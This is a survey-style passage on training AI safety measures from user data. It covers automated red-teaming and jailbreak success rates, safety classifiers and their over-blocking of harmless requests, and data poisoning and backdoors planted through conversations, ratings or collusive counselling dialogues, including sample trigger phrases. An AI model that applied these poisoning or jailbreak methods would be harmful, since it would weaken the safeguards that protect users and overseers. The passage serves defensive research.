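Generated attacks are the strongest alternative to user logs, but in 2024 they still had a serious weakness. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) noted that it was difficult to make attacks both varied and successful. Earlier methods usually achieved only one of the two. Beutel and colleagues had their system first choose varied goals and then learn to achieve them.

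WildTeaming's results from the same year suggested that real users could help make attacks more varied. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming found a successful attack about as often as PAIR, an automated method in which a model keeps revising its own attack (79.9% versus 78.6%). The researchers then gave each method 30 tries to find one, two, three, four and five clearly different successful attacks. WildTeaming's average success rate across these five targets was 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR.

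They also found that logged attacks used an average of 6.26 tactics per prompt, compared with 3.93 to 4.68 for three automated methods and 1.77 to 2.07 for three older safety datasets. These figures probably overstate the logged attacks' advantage, because the researchers had kept only prompts that had succeeded against a model, and GPT-4 searched for tactics with a starting list drawn from those same prompts. The total numbers of distinct tactics are even harder to compare, because they come from 16,854 logged prompts but only 400 or 500 prompts from most of the other sources.

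By 2026 the advantage had shifted towards attack generators. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained by reinforcement learning against a group of defending models. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. In a test against GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attempts to override its instructions. According to OpenAI, this training did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

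OpenAI says human red-teaming produces valuable examples but can't supply the volume and diversity needed for training. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) stresses that generators can also find a weakness before anyone exploits it. An attack appears in the logs only after somebody has tried it on the public system.

The 84% and 13% figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads. This is a different problem from a user trying, over a long conversation, to talk a chatbot into something it would normally refuse. GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which few other developers could afford. For the rest, real logs or public data derived from them may still be the cheapest source of varied attacks.

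The cleanest comparison would be to train one model on logged attacks and another on the same number of generated ones, with equally good answers, and then test both on new attacks by real users. WildTeaming comes closest, but it compares the attacks themselves, not models trained on them. Its method suggests a compromise, in which a company studies real conversations to learn what people try and then has a model write a large number of new examples for training. This keeps the examples close to what people do and leaves the users' own words out of the training data.

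### The people who read the material

Someone usually has to read at least part of the material, which can include threats, sexual abuse and detailed descriptions of violence. Anthropic says its contracts with data-work platforms set wellness standards for crowdworkers, who do tasks such as safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Such standards can help, and a company can also design the work so that people read less of the material.

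The amount of manual reading varies widely between methods. Piet and colleagues manually examined 1,200 WildChat prompts that had led to toxic answers and found 54 jailbreaks, or about one in every 22 prompts. The WildTeaming researchers read around 200 of their 16,850 prompts, just over 1%, before giving the task to GPT-4. Removing duplicates first would also reduce the reading, since about two thirds of the messages that matched jailbreak phrases in LMSYS-Chat-1M were repeats.

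Using generated attacks still exposes people to harmful material if they have to grade the results, and crowdworkers paid to invent attacks have to think about such material too. The risk to reviewers is a good reason to limit how much people read, but not by itself a reason to delete the conversations, because software can process most of them.

### Old attacks and clean tests

Attackers change their methods, partly because companies train models to resist the old ones. Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained on one month of jailbreaks missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A chatbot's refusals may become outdated in a similar way, and updating them takes longer than updating a detector because retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Safety training is often months behind the latest attacks. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang,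 Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to anticipate attacks by continually training a model against an attacker that looks for new strategies.

A model can also learn to recognise the attacks it trained on without becoming much safer in general. In the WildJailbreak results, the model trained only on harmful requests failed on 0.2% of new attacks generated the same way as its training data, but on 36.7% of jailbreaks from elsewhere. A developer who had run only the first test would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe against jailbreaks.

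An attack used in training can't serve as a clean test afterwards, because the model may have learned only to refuse that wording. Setting aside a random fifth of the logs doesn't solve the problem, because people copy each other's jailbreaks. If the same text occurs three times and one copy lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%. Developers therefore need to remove duplicates before dividing the data, keep variants of an attack in the same split, and preferably train on earlier conversations and test on later ones.

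Public datasets make it harder to keep test attacks separate from training data. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses 2,000 WildJailbreak attacks and 210 harmless look-alikes as a test. These can be a fair test for a model that has never trained on WildJailbreak, but training on Tulu 3 exposes a model to tens of thousands of prompts made by the same process. Switching to WildGuardMix doesn't guarantee an independent test, because that dataset is derived from WildJailbreak.

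For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI generated half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test with an attacker model that it had not used for training. It also held back attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt. That is a demanding standard. If each attempt had an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of resisting all $n$ would be

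$$(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding ($p = 0.01$), a model would resist 100 attempts in a row only about 37% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed than this calculation assumes.

Developers can still use attacks from a model's training to check whether an old fault has come back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes checking GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. To test how a model handles unfamiliar attacks, a developer has to keep some recent conversations out of training, which it can't do if it has deleted them all or trained on them all.

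## Training safety classifiers on flagged conversations

A company can keep a jailbreak out of its chatbot's training data and still use it to train a safety classifier, which has to recognise harmful text but doesn't write any. Many classifiers are themselves language models. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. Training on insults might make that model ruder in conversation, but it is used only to classify text.

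A classifier also needs harmful examples because it has to learn where harmless messages end and harmful ones begin, whereas a chatbot can learn politeness from polite answers alone. As with refusal training, though, the harmful examples don't have to come from users if invented ones work just as well.

### Labels, rare examples and thresholds

Suppose a reviewer labels the request for a fake bank email as harmful. The classifier gives the request a probability $p$ of being harmful, and training lowers this loss:

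$$L = -\left[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

The label $y$ is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. When $y$ is 1, the loss is about 2.3 if $p$ is 0.1, and it falls to about 0.1 if training raises $p$ to 0.9. This formula does not reward the classifier for writing the email.

The labels have to be consistent, which is hard when reviewers disagree about what counts as hateful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, when building its moderation tool, held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and rewrote its instructions afterwards. To find mistakes, the company split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. Auditors checked a sample of the examples where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled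 all of those examples.

Harmful examples are also rare. In OpenAI's traffic at the time, 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Companies can't collect some training examples themselves, such as images that are illegal to possess. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes using an outside organisation's classifier for these images.

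Harmless examples matter just as much, especially those that look harmful, which researchers call hard negatives. In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing the phrase "all immigrants" were hateful, and OpenAI's model learned to classify the phrase itself as hate. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which describes a family of open classifiers, pairs "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model doesn't learn to associate the word "make" with harm. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) pairs whole topics, such as fascism with the history of fascism.

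Finally, the developer chooses a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. If missing an attack costs $C_m$ and blocking a harmless request costs $C_b$, blocking is worthwhile when $pC_m > (1-p)C_b$, so the best threshold is

$$\tau = \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as missing an attack, the threshold for blocking is 0.5. If missing an attack is 99 times worse, the threshold is 0.01, and the classifier will block some requests that are almost certainly harmless. These thresholds are right only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities. The scores often aren't, so developers usually set thresholds by testing on ordinary conversations, where false alarms can outnumber real attacks.

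Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes deliberately making this trade for Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. The company set its classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and called the extra blocking a safety margin. The biology classifier was even stricter, and initially blocked almost every biology question and passed it to a less capable model. Better training data can reduce both kinds of mistake, while moving the threshold only exchanges one for the other. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the biology classifier's rules, made new training data from them and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests.

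### Evidence that real conversations help

In 2023, most moderation models had been trained on text from social media, where people post opinions, but chatbot users mostly ask questions and give instructions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested in *ToxicChat* whether those models also worked on chatbot prompts. They collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent over two weeks to Vicuna, an open chatbot, and labelled them with help from automated tools. Of these, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks.

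The existing tools were bad at detecting toxic prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 11.7% of them, though 84.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. Google's Perspective API caught 2.7%. HateBERT, a model for detecting abuse, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic.

Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on half of ToxicChat. The table gives the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of toxic prompts caught).

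| Training data | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 28.4 | 4.7% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (web text) | 47.7 | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of older conversational systems) | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| Six older datasets combined | 42.7 | 5.1% |
| The other half of ToxicChat | 72.1 | 83.5% |

ConvAbuse, which is closest to chatbot conversations, was the best of the older datasets, and combining it with five others made the results worse. The comparison favours ToxicChat, because its training and test prompts came from the same website in the same fortnight, and some of the jailbreaks may have been copies of each other. A model trained on prompts from Vicuna's users would probably do less well on prompts from another company's users.

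OpenAI's account of its moderation tool gives similar results for a commercial service. The company used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose what people label next:

1. Take a large random sample of production traffic, mask personal details and score every item with the current model.
2. Select some items at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the model is least certain.
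3. Adjust the selection for variety and have people label it.
4. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset and start again.

To test active learning, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, the model scored 500,000 production samples and the researchers picked about 2,000 for labelling. Around 40% of the samples chosen by active learning were undesirable in some way, compared with 3.4% of random ones. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or about 37 examples per round instead of two. After three rounds, the model trained with active learning performed better in every category than one trained on random samples.

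In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues compared sources of training data. They trained one model on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled production samples. They tested all three on production traffic. The scores combine precision and recall over all possible thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

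| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic data | Plus production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The third model also had the most data, but quantity alone doesn't explain its advantage. When the researchers instead added a large amount of unchecked synthetic text to their labelled data, the model got worse. That text came from GPT-3, though, and newer models write far better examples.

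WildGuard suggests that a small number of real conversations can be enough to improve a safety classifier. Only 1,888 of its 86,759 training examples, about 2%, were real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Leaving them out lowered its F1 score on ToxicChat by 10.3 points, but its score on the developers' own synthetic test set fell only from 88.9 to 88.7. Testing only on synthetic prompts would therefore have made the real ones look useless. The 10.3-point drop may understate how much WildGuard depends on real conversations, because the developers also wrote its synthetic jailbreaks using tactics that WildTeaming had collected from chat logs.

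Newer classifiers score much higher on ToxicChat than 2023 tools, but the scores depend heavily on who runs the test. The table's first column gives the Qwen Team's own results. The second comes from *Exstill* (2026), whose developer compared its own classifiers with others. The third comes from a test of 15 open classifiers.

| Classifier | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | *Exstill* | Oblakov and colleagues |
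|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 82.8 | 83.1 | 58 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 77.7 | 77.9 | 55 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | 51.3 | 50.9 | 26 |

Oblakov and colleagues warn that an unexpectedly low score may reflect their test set-up as well as the model. Scores also depend on how borderline material is counted. Qwen3Guard labels such material "controversial", and its score of 82.8 counts it as safe. Counting it as unsafe lowers the score to 69.5 but raises the score on another test, Aegis, from 76.3 to 90.8. *CourtGuard* (2026) traced many disagreements over ToxicChat's labels to conversations in which a user attempts a jailbreak and the chatbot refuses. Because these conversations combine a hostile request with a harmless outcome, the right label depends on which of the two the classifier is supposed to judge.

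A classifier with a high F1 score can also raise many false alarms. In the *Exstill* comparison, the two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless test items, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8%. Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training examples mix human-annotated and synthetic data, so its results don't show whether real conversations are still necessary.

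### Classifiers trained on synthetic data

The best evidence that they aren't comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to block jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological and other weapons. They started with a constitution, here a list of plain-language rules for what is and isn't allowed. For example, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

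The researchers used a model without safety training to write requests covering each rule, then harmful and harmless answers. They used software to multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and another model to generate further attacks. To reduce false alarms, they added ordinary harmless requests from contractors, not from Claude's users. They trained one classifier to check what users wrote and another to check Claude's answer as it appeared, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

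Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every harmful question in a subject. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable. An improved version, focused on chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% while refusing only an extra 0.38% of production traffic. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that bug bounty participants eventually found one universal jailbreak.

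*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that uses less computing power. The new classifier reads requests and answers together, because the old ones judged them separately and missed some attacks in which each half looked harmless on its own. A simple probe first checks Claude's internal activity and sends only about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier, so the system adds only around 1% to the computing power needed. In a month of testing on production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

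Testers found one serious weakness in the new system in 198,000 attempts to break it over about 1,700 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the old rate they would have expected to find about four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with a roughly 12% chance of finding no more than one. The improvement in refusals is also smaller than it first appears, because Anthropic's more recent version of the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, not 0.38%.

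Anthropic still used real conversations, setting the thresholds with WildChat and measuring refusals on production traffic. It also tested the classifiers on attacks by human red-teamers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers. So the results show that a company can train a strong classifier without its users' conversations, but they don't show that it can check the classifier without them.

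The subject probably helped, too, because rules about weapons can be fairly precise and a model can write many variations on a forbidden question. It's harder to write down what distinguishes harassment from banter. Still, the approach can work for other subjects. *BARRED* (2026) generated training data from a description of a policy and a few unlabelled examples. On four tasks, including checks on conversations and on regulatory compliance, 3-billion-parameter models trained on this data matched or beat much larger ones.

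### Learning from a handful of attacks

Synthetic data can only cover attacks that a person or model has thought of. When a new attack appears, a company may need very few real examples to respond. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six published jailbreak strategies. They started with one successful example of each, had a language model write about 1,000 variations per strategy, and fine-tuned a classifier on the variations and harmless WildChat prompts.

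The attacks' success rate fell by 99.6% on new prompts using the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Much of the improvement came from the generated variations. When the classifier was trained on only the original examples, repeated to match the size of the full set, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% with the full set.

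Six real examples are a tiny fraction of what a large provider logs in a day, but someone has to find them. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check could recognise harmful answers after the chatbot had given them. They also point out that responding quickly does not help if a single answer can do great damage. The six strategies came from research papers, so the results might not carry over to strategies that determined users invent.

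Anthropic had to do something similar in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Within weeks, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic learned of the technique from researchers, not by searching users' conversations, but a company that immediately deleted every flagged conversation would have to rely entirely on such reports.

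### Inherited blind spots

Flagged conversations are a biased sample because they include only what the current classifier detects. Suppose a million conversations include 8,000 with open threats and 2,000 with a new kind of jailbreak. If the classifier catches 95% of the threats but only 5% of the jailbreaks, it flags 7,600 threats and 100 jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are then 20% of the harmful conversations but only 1.3% of the harmful conversations it flags.

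If the company then treats every unflagged conversation as harmless, 1,900 jailbreaks enter the next training set with the wrong label, 19 times as many as have the right one. The new classifier learns to classify such conversations as harmless. The company may not notice, because the old classifier, which caught 77% of the harmful conversations, would score 100% on a test built only from its own flags.

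WildGuard took a similar risk by using OpenAI's moderation tool to label its real prompts. If the tool missed toxic prompts at the same rate as in ToxicChat, about 60 of the 944 prompts labelled harmless were toxic. Adding the real prompts still improved WildGuard, so biased labels don't always make data useless for training. For ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues had also used an automated tool, but to skip prompts that were almost certainly harmless. They set its cutoff very low and checked it on a trial set, where it missed only one of 48 toxic prompts.

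Classifiers can also fall behind because language changes. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026) tested two safety classifiers on newly coined Chinese words that look harmless but have toxic meanings. Both were much less accurate on these words than on a general test set. A classifier that doesn't recognise a new insult won't flag conversations containing it, so they will be missing from the flagged data used to train the next classifier.

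The most reliable remedy is to label some conversations at random, whatever their score, as OpenAI did. To have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that occurs in a share $q$ of conversations, a company needs a random sample of about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

In the example above, the missed jailbreaks make up 0.19% of conversations, so reading about 1,600 would be enough. For a problem that affects one conversation in 10,000, the company would need to read 30,000. That is a lot of reading for one example, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that one can be enough to start with. A slower, more capable model could do most of the reading, as long as people check some of the conversations it passes as harmless.

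User reports help with the opposite mistake, because people complain when a classifier blocks a reasonable question. Anthropic asked for such feedback when it relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards. But few attackers report that their jailbreak worked, so a company that relied on complaints alone would gradually make its classifier more permissive. It also needs to reward people for reporting successful attacks. Anthropic set up a programme for this when it restored access to Fable 5.

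### What a classifier can reveal

A classifier can memorise private text even though it doesn't write to users. There is little direct evidence of this. Markov and colleagues removed words from training examples until the model no longer scored them as clearly harmful. On average, only 16 of about 722 characters remained, usually an offensive word or phrase. In a few cases, the remaining text was long and close to the original, which suggested that the model had memorised the example.

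Much depends on what the developer trains the classifier to predict. Oblakov and colleagues computed the loss only on the verdict and the marker that ends it, so their model had no direct reason to learn to reproduce the conversation. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier had a second objective:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{verdict}}$$

The term $L_{\text{text}}$ trains the model to predict the conversation itself, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The term is meant to make training more stable, but with real conversations it could also lead the model to memorise names or medical details. Sharma and colleagues avoided most of this risk by using synthetic data.

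A simple probe can store much less information than a separate classifier. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs only about 190,000 weights of its own, while even a small separate classifier has billions.

Someone who has a copy of a conversation might be able to tell that a classifier was trained on it if the classifier's score is unusually confident. This is easier when the classifier's parameters are public than when it only blocks or allows messages. A company that trains on real conversations can lower the risk by masking personal details, removing duplicates and keeping the classifier private. It can also train on versions of the conversations rewritten by a model.

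Publishing the conversations themselves is riskier. Lin and colleagues removed the personal details they could find in ToxicChat but still put the dataset behind an access form, because attackers could search it for prompts that get past classifiers trained on it.

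## Users who try to corrupt the training data

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company shut it down after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets because it had begun to deny the Holocaust and post racist and sexist abuse. It is still unclear how much of this Tay learned from its users.

### What users did to Tay

Users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to, so many of its offensive tweets were the users' own words. But Tay also wrote offensive tweets that users hadn't dictated. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up.

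Microsoft advertised its chatbot Tay as getting smarter the more people chatted with it. Fortune (2016) quoted the company's first explanation of Tay's behaviour: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The BBC's *Tay* reported that Microsoft later apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users.

Microsoft built Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, but the company has not made clear whether users' messages changed the model. Tay could repeat a user's sentence without being trained on it, and its answer about the Holocaust could have come from recent conversations or from the original data. Tay is therefore weak evidence that users can corrupt a model's training. It better supports the case for checking users' messages before they shape a chatbot's public replies.

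A filter for rude words would not have been enough to protect Tay, because a person can deny the Holocaust without swearing. Tay already had some filters for vulgarity, according to Microsoft sources quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

Companies select which logged conversations and ratings to train on, so someone who wants to influence the next model has to get examples through that selection. Placing examples in training data to change what the trained model does is called data poisoning. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, warns that the resulting weaknesses may be hard to detect and that an attacker may not need to change any labels.

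### Helpers and trolls

Meta had Tay in mind when it opened BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022. Shuster and colleagues planned to train on users' conversations in large batches instead of updating the model as people talked, which left time to look for bad data. The company had to deal with both rude messages and users who gave false feedback.

To compare ways of doing this, Ju and colleagues built a test called SafetyMix. The task was to train a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when some of the people labelling them were lying. The researchers started with 30,000 messages by crowdworkers, 10% of them unsafe. Half the messages were ordinary, and the crowdworkers had written the other half to be hard to classify, for instance by being offensive without using offensive words.

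The researchers divided these messages among simulated users, with about ten each. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls of a single type. Each training set had only 200 messages, which kept the task difficult. The trained classifier labelled 1,000 messages that no troll had labelled. The table gives its error rate, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

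| Type of troll | What the troll does | Ordinary training | Suspicious users and examples removed | All planted errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | – | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | Gives the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Does the same with hard messages | 29% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Labels at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Marks everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
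| Unsafe | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Sends only hard, unsafe messages and marks them safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

Only the researchers could produce the last column, because they knew which labels were false. For the column before it, they looked for false labels much as OpenAI had done for its moderation tool. They trained models on part of the data, used them to predict the labels in the rest, and treated a label as suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction. They dropped all examples from users with too many suspicious labels, then dropped the remaining suspicious examples.

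Both steps were necessary against standard trolls. Removing only suspicious examples left an error rate of 19%, and removing only suspicious users left 23%. A troll who lies 80% of the time still supplies some correct labels, so removing all of a user's data also discards good examples. Judging each example on its own ignores the evidence from the user's other examples.

Against gaslight trolls, every removal method raised the error rate, from 21% with no defence to between 28% and 38%. Removing whole users gave the highest rate, 38%. Everything it removed had come from trolls, but it missed more than a third of their examples. Ju and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was the lack of correctly labelled examples of the same kind of message. If every subtle insult in the training data is marked safe, a model can't learn from that data that the label is wrong.

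### Scoring a user as well as an example

Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler method, which gives each example a score that depends partly on the user's other examples:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

Here $f(x)$ is how plausible the label on example $x$ looks, from 0 to 1, and $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other examples. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much $f(x)$ counts relative to $g$. Suppose a user marks a message safe and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, but the user's other labels average 0.2. At equal weights, the score is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$. If the company removes every example that scores below 0.6, it removes this one, though it would have kept it based on $f(x)$ alone.

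The method can also keep useful data that would otherwise be discarded. If a reliable user's other labels average 0.9, a surprising label with a plausibility of 0.4 scores 0.65 and stays. Surprising but correct labels are the most useful for training a classifier. But an attacker who first submits many reliable labels could get false ones kept in the same way.

In SafetyMix, this score cut the error rate for standard trolls from 31% to 15%, but barely helped against trolls who marked everything unsafe. Ju and colleagues then tried it on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations, which crowdworkers had judged good or bad. It identified the bad messages more accurately than a method that assessed each message separately. However, these messages were poor or rude, and few people who send nonsense to a chatbot are trying to corrupt the training of a later model.

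### When the trolls outnumber the helpers

All of these methods assume that most of the evidence comes from honest users. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) drops that assumption by having several users rate each message. A troll who reliably gives the wrong answer is then as informative as a helper, because the company can reverse the troll's answers.

For example, suppose 70% of messages are safe. A helper who is right 95% of the time marks a message safe, and a troll who is wrong 95% of the time marks it unsafe. The odds that it is safe are

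$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 842$$

or more than 99.8%. A user who picks labels at random would multiply the odds by 1 and add nothing.

In practice, the company doesn't know who the trolls are. Ilagan used a statistical method that sorts messages into two groups based on patterns of agreement in the ratings, then assumed that the larger group was the safe one. In a simulation with 50 users and five ratings for each of 200 messages, this labeled the messages very accurately even when 90% of users were trolls, as long as the trolls lied consistently. When 90% were trolls who mostly answered at random, the method failed and sometimes did worse than a simple majority vote.

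Each user had to rate about 20 messages, five times as many as Ju and colleagues' approach would have needed. On a real service, some of those messages would come from other people's conversations, which would reduce privacy.

### How much poison an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a few bad examples can affect a model even when they are mixed with billions of good ones. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. They tried to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise.

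They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more text in proportion to their size. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size, though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which for the 13-billion-parameter model was

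$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the training data.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Llama still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests of ability, so a developer running those tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

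The figure of 250 documents is for a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, which is easy to learn and not very dangerous. More complicated behaviour might take more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this pretraining backdoor would survive a realistic course of post-training, though further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. The 250 documents must also reach the training set, and an attacker on a chatbot controls only how many conversations go into the log.

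If a company picks 1% of its logged conversations at random, an attacker needs to send about 25,000 conversations to get 250 of them into the training data. Removing near-duplicates, as Meta did for its AI characters, makes this harder because the attacker can't send the same conversation repeatedly. Being selective about which conversations to use may therefore be a good defence, unlike adding clean data.

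### Poisoning through ratings

Loss masking keeps the model from learning to imitate the user's words, but an attacker may still be able to corrupt the training data by influencing what the chatbot says and then approving of it.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate answers. The user worded prompts so that the model gave a false answer some of the time and a true one the rest of the time, then gave the false answers a thumbs up. Such a conversation need not be rude, and the model itself writes the text that the company later rewards.

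The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter open model on 2,000 rated answers, a tenth of them malicious. One aim was to make the model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. The model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Even 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones produced a rate of 73%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

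Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it is. When the researchers asked about the wag, an invented animal, without offering choices, the model went back to its old answer. It took 5,000 malicious ratings among 10,000 to make it give the false answer in 16% of cases. Insecure code was an exception, as 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks skipped a security check after just 200 malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows. If so, reinforcing bad habits is a more serious risk than teaching false facts.

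Both models in the study were small and open, and a commercial provider may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. Still, ratings deserve at least as much suspicion as text, especially if clicking a rating can also add a conversation to the training data when the user has opted out.

Ratings can affect a chatbot even if the rated conversation never enters its training data. Companies often use ratings to train a reward model, which then scores new answers. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes an attack in which planted preferences make a chatbot speak well or badly of a chosen subject. The more thoroughly the attack poisoned the reward model, the more often the chatbot gave the answers the attacker wanted, and repeated rounds of training strengthened this relationship. Every attack failed below a certain level of poisoning, and it was generally harder to make the chatbot negative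 than positive. A company that excludes hostile users' conversations from its chatbot's training data but still uses their ratings is only partly protected.

The trigger for a backdoor can be an ordinary phrase. *PoisonBench* (2024), a test of how poisoned preference data affects models, used the question "What do you think?" as a trigger. The question appears in too many conversations for any company to filter them all out.

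### Kind words in a counselling session

The clearest evidence that a filter for hostility misses well-made poisoned data comes from a November 2026 paper, *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*. In it, Xia, Shang and Zhang imagine a company that collects counselling conversations to fine-tune a model. Two contributors collude, one as the client and the other as the counsellor. Their conversations are warm and sensible, except that whenever the client uses a certain phrase expressing despair, the counsellor steers the client towards medication.

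The researchers tested two filters based on lists of words and rules, and the safety classifier Qwen3Guard, which assessed each reply in context. The word filters removed none of the poisoned conversations, and Qwen3Guard removed two or three out of 500 (0.4% to 0.6%). A counsellor who mentions medication to a desperate client has usually said nothing unsafe, so these results don't really show a failure of Qwen3Guard. The harm lies in the pattern across conversations, and the filter checked them one at a time.

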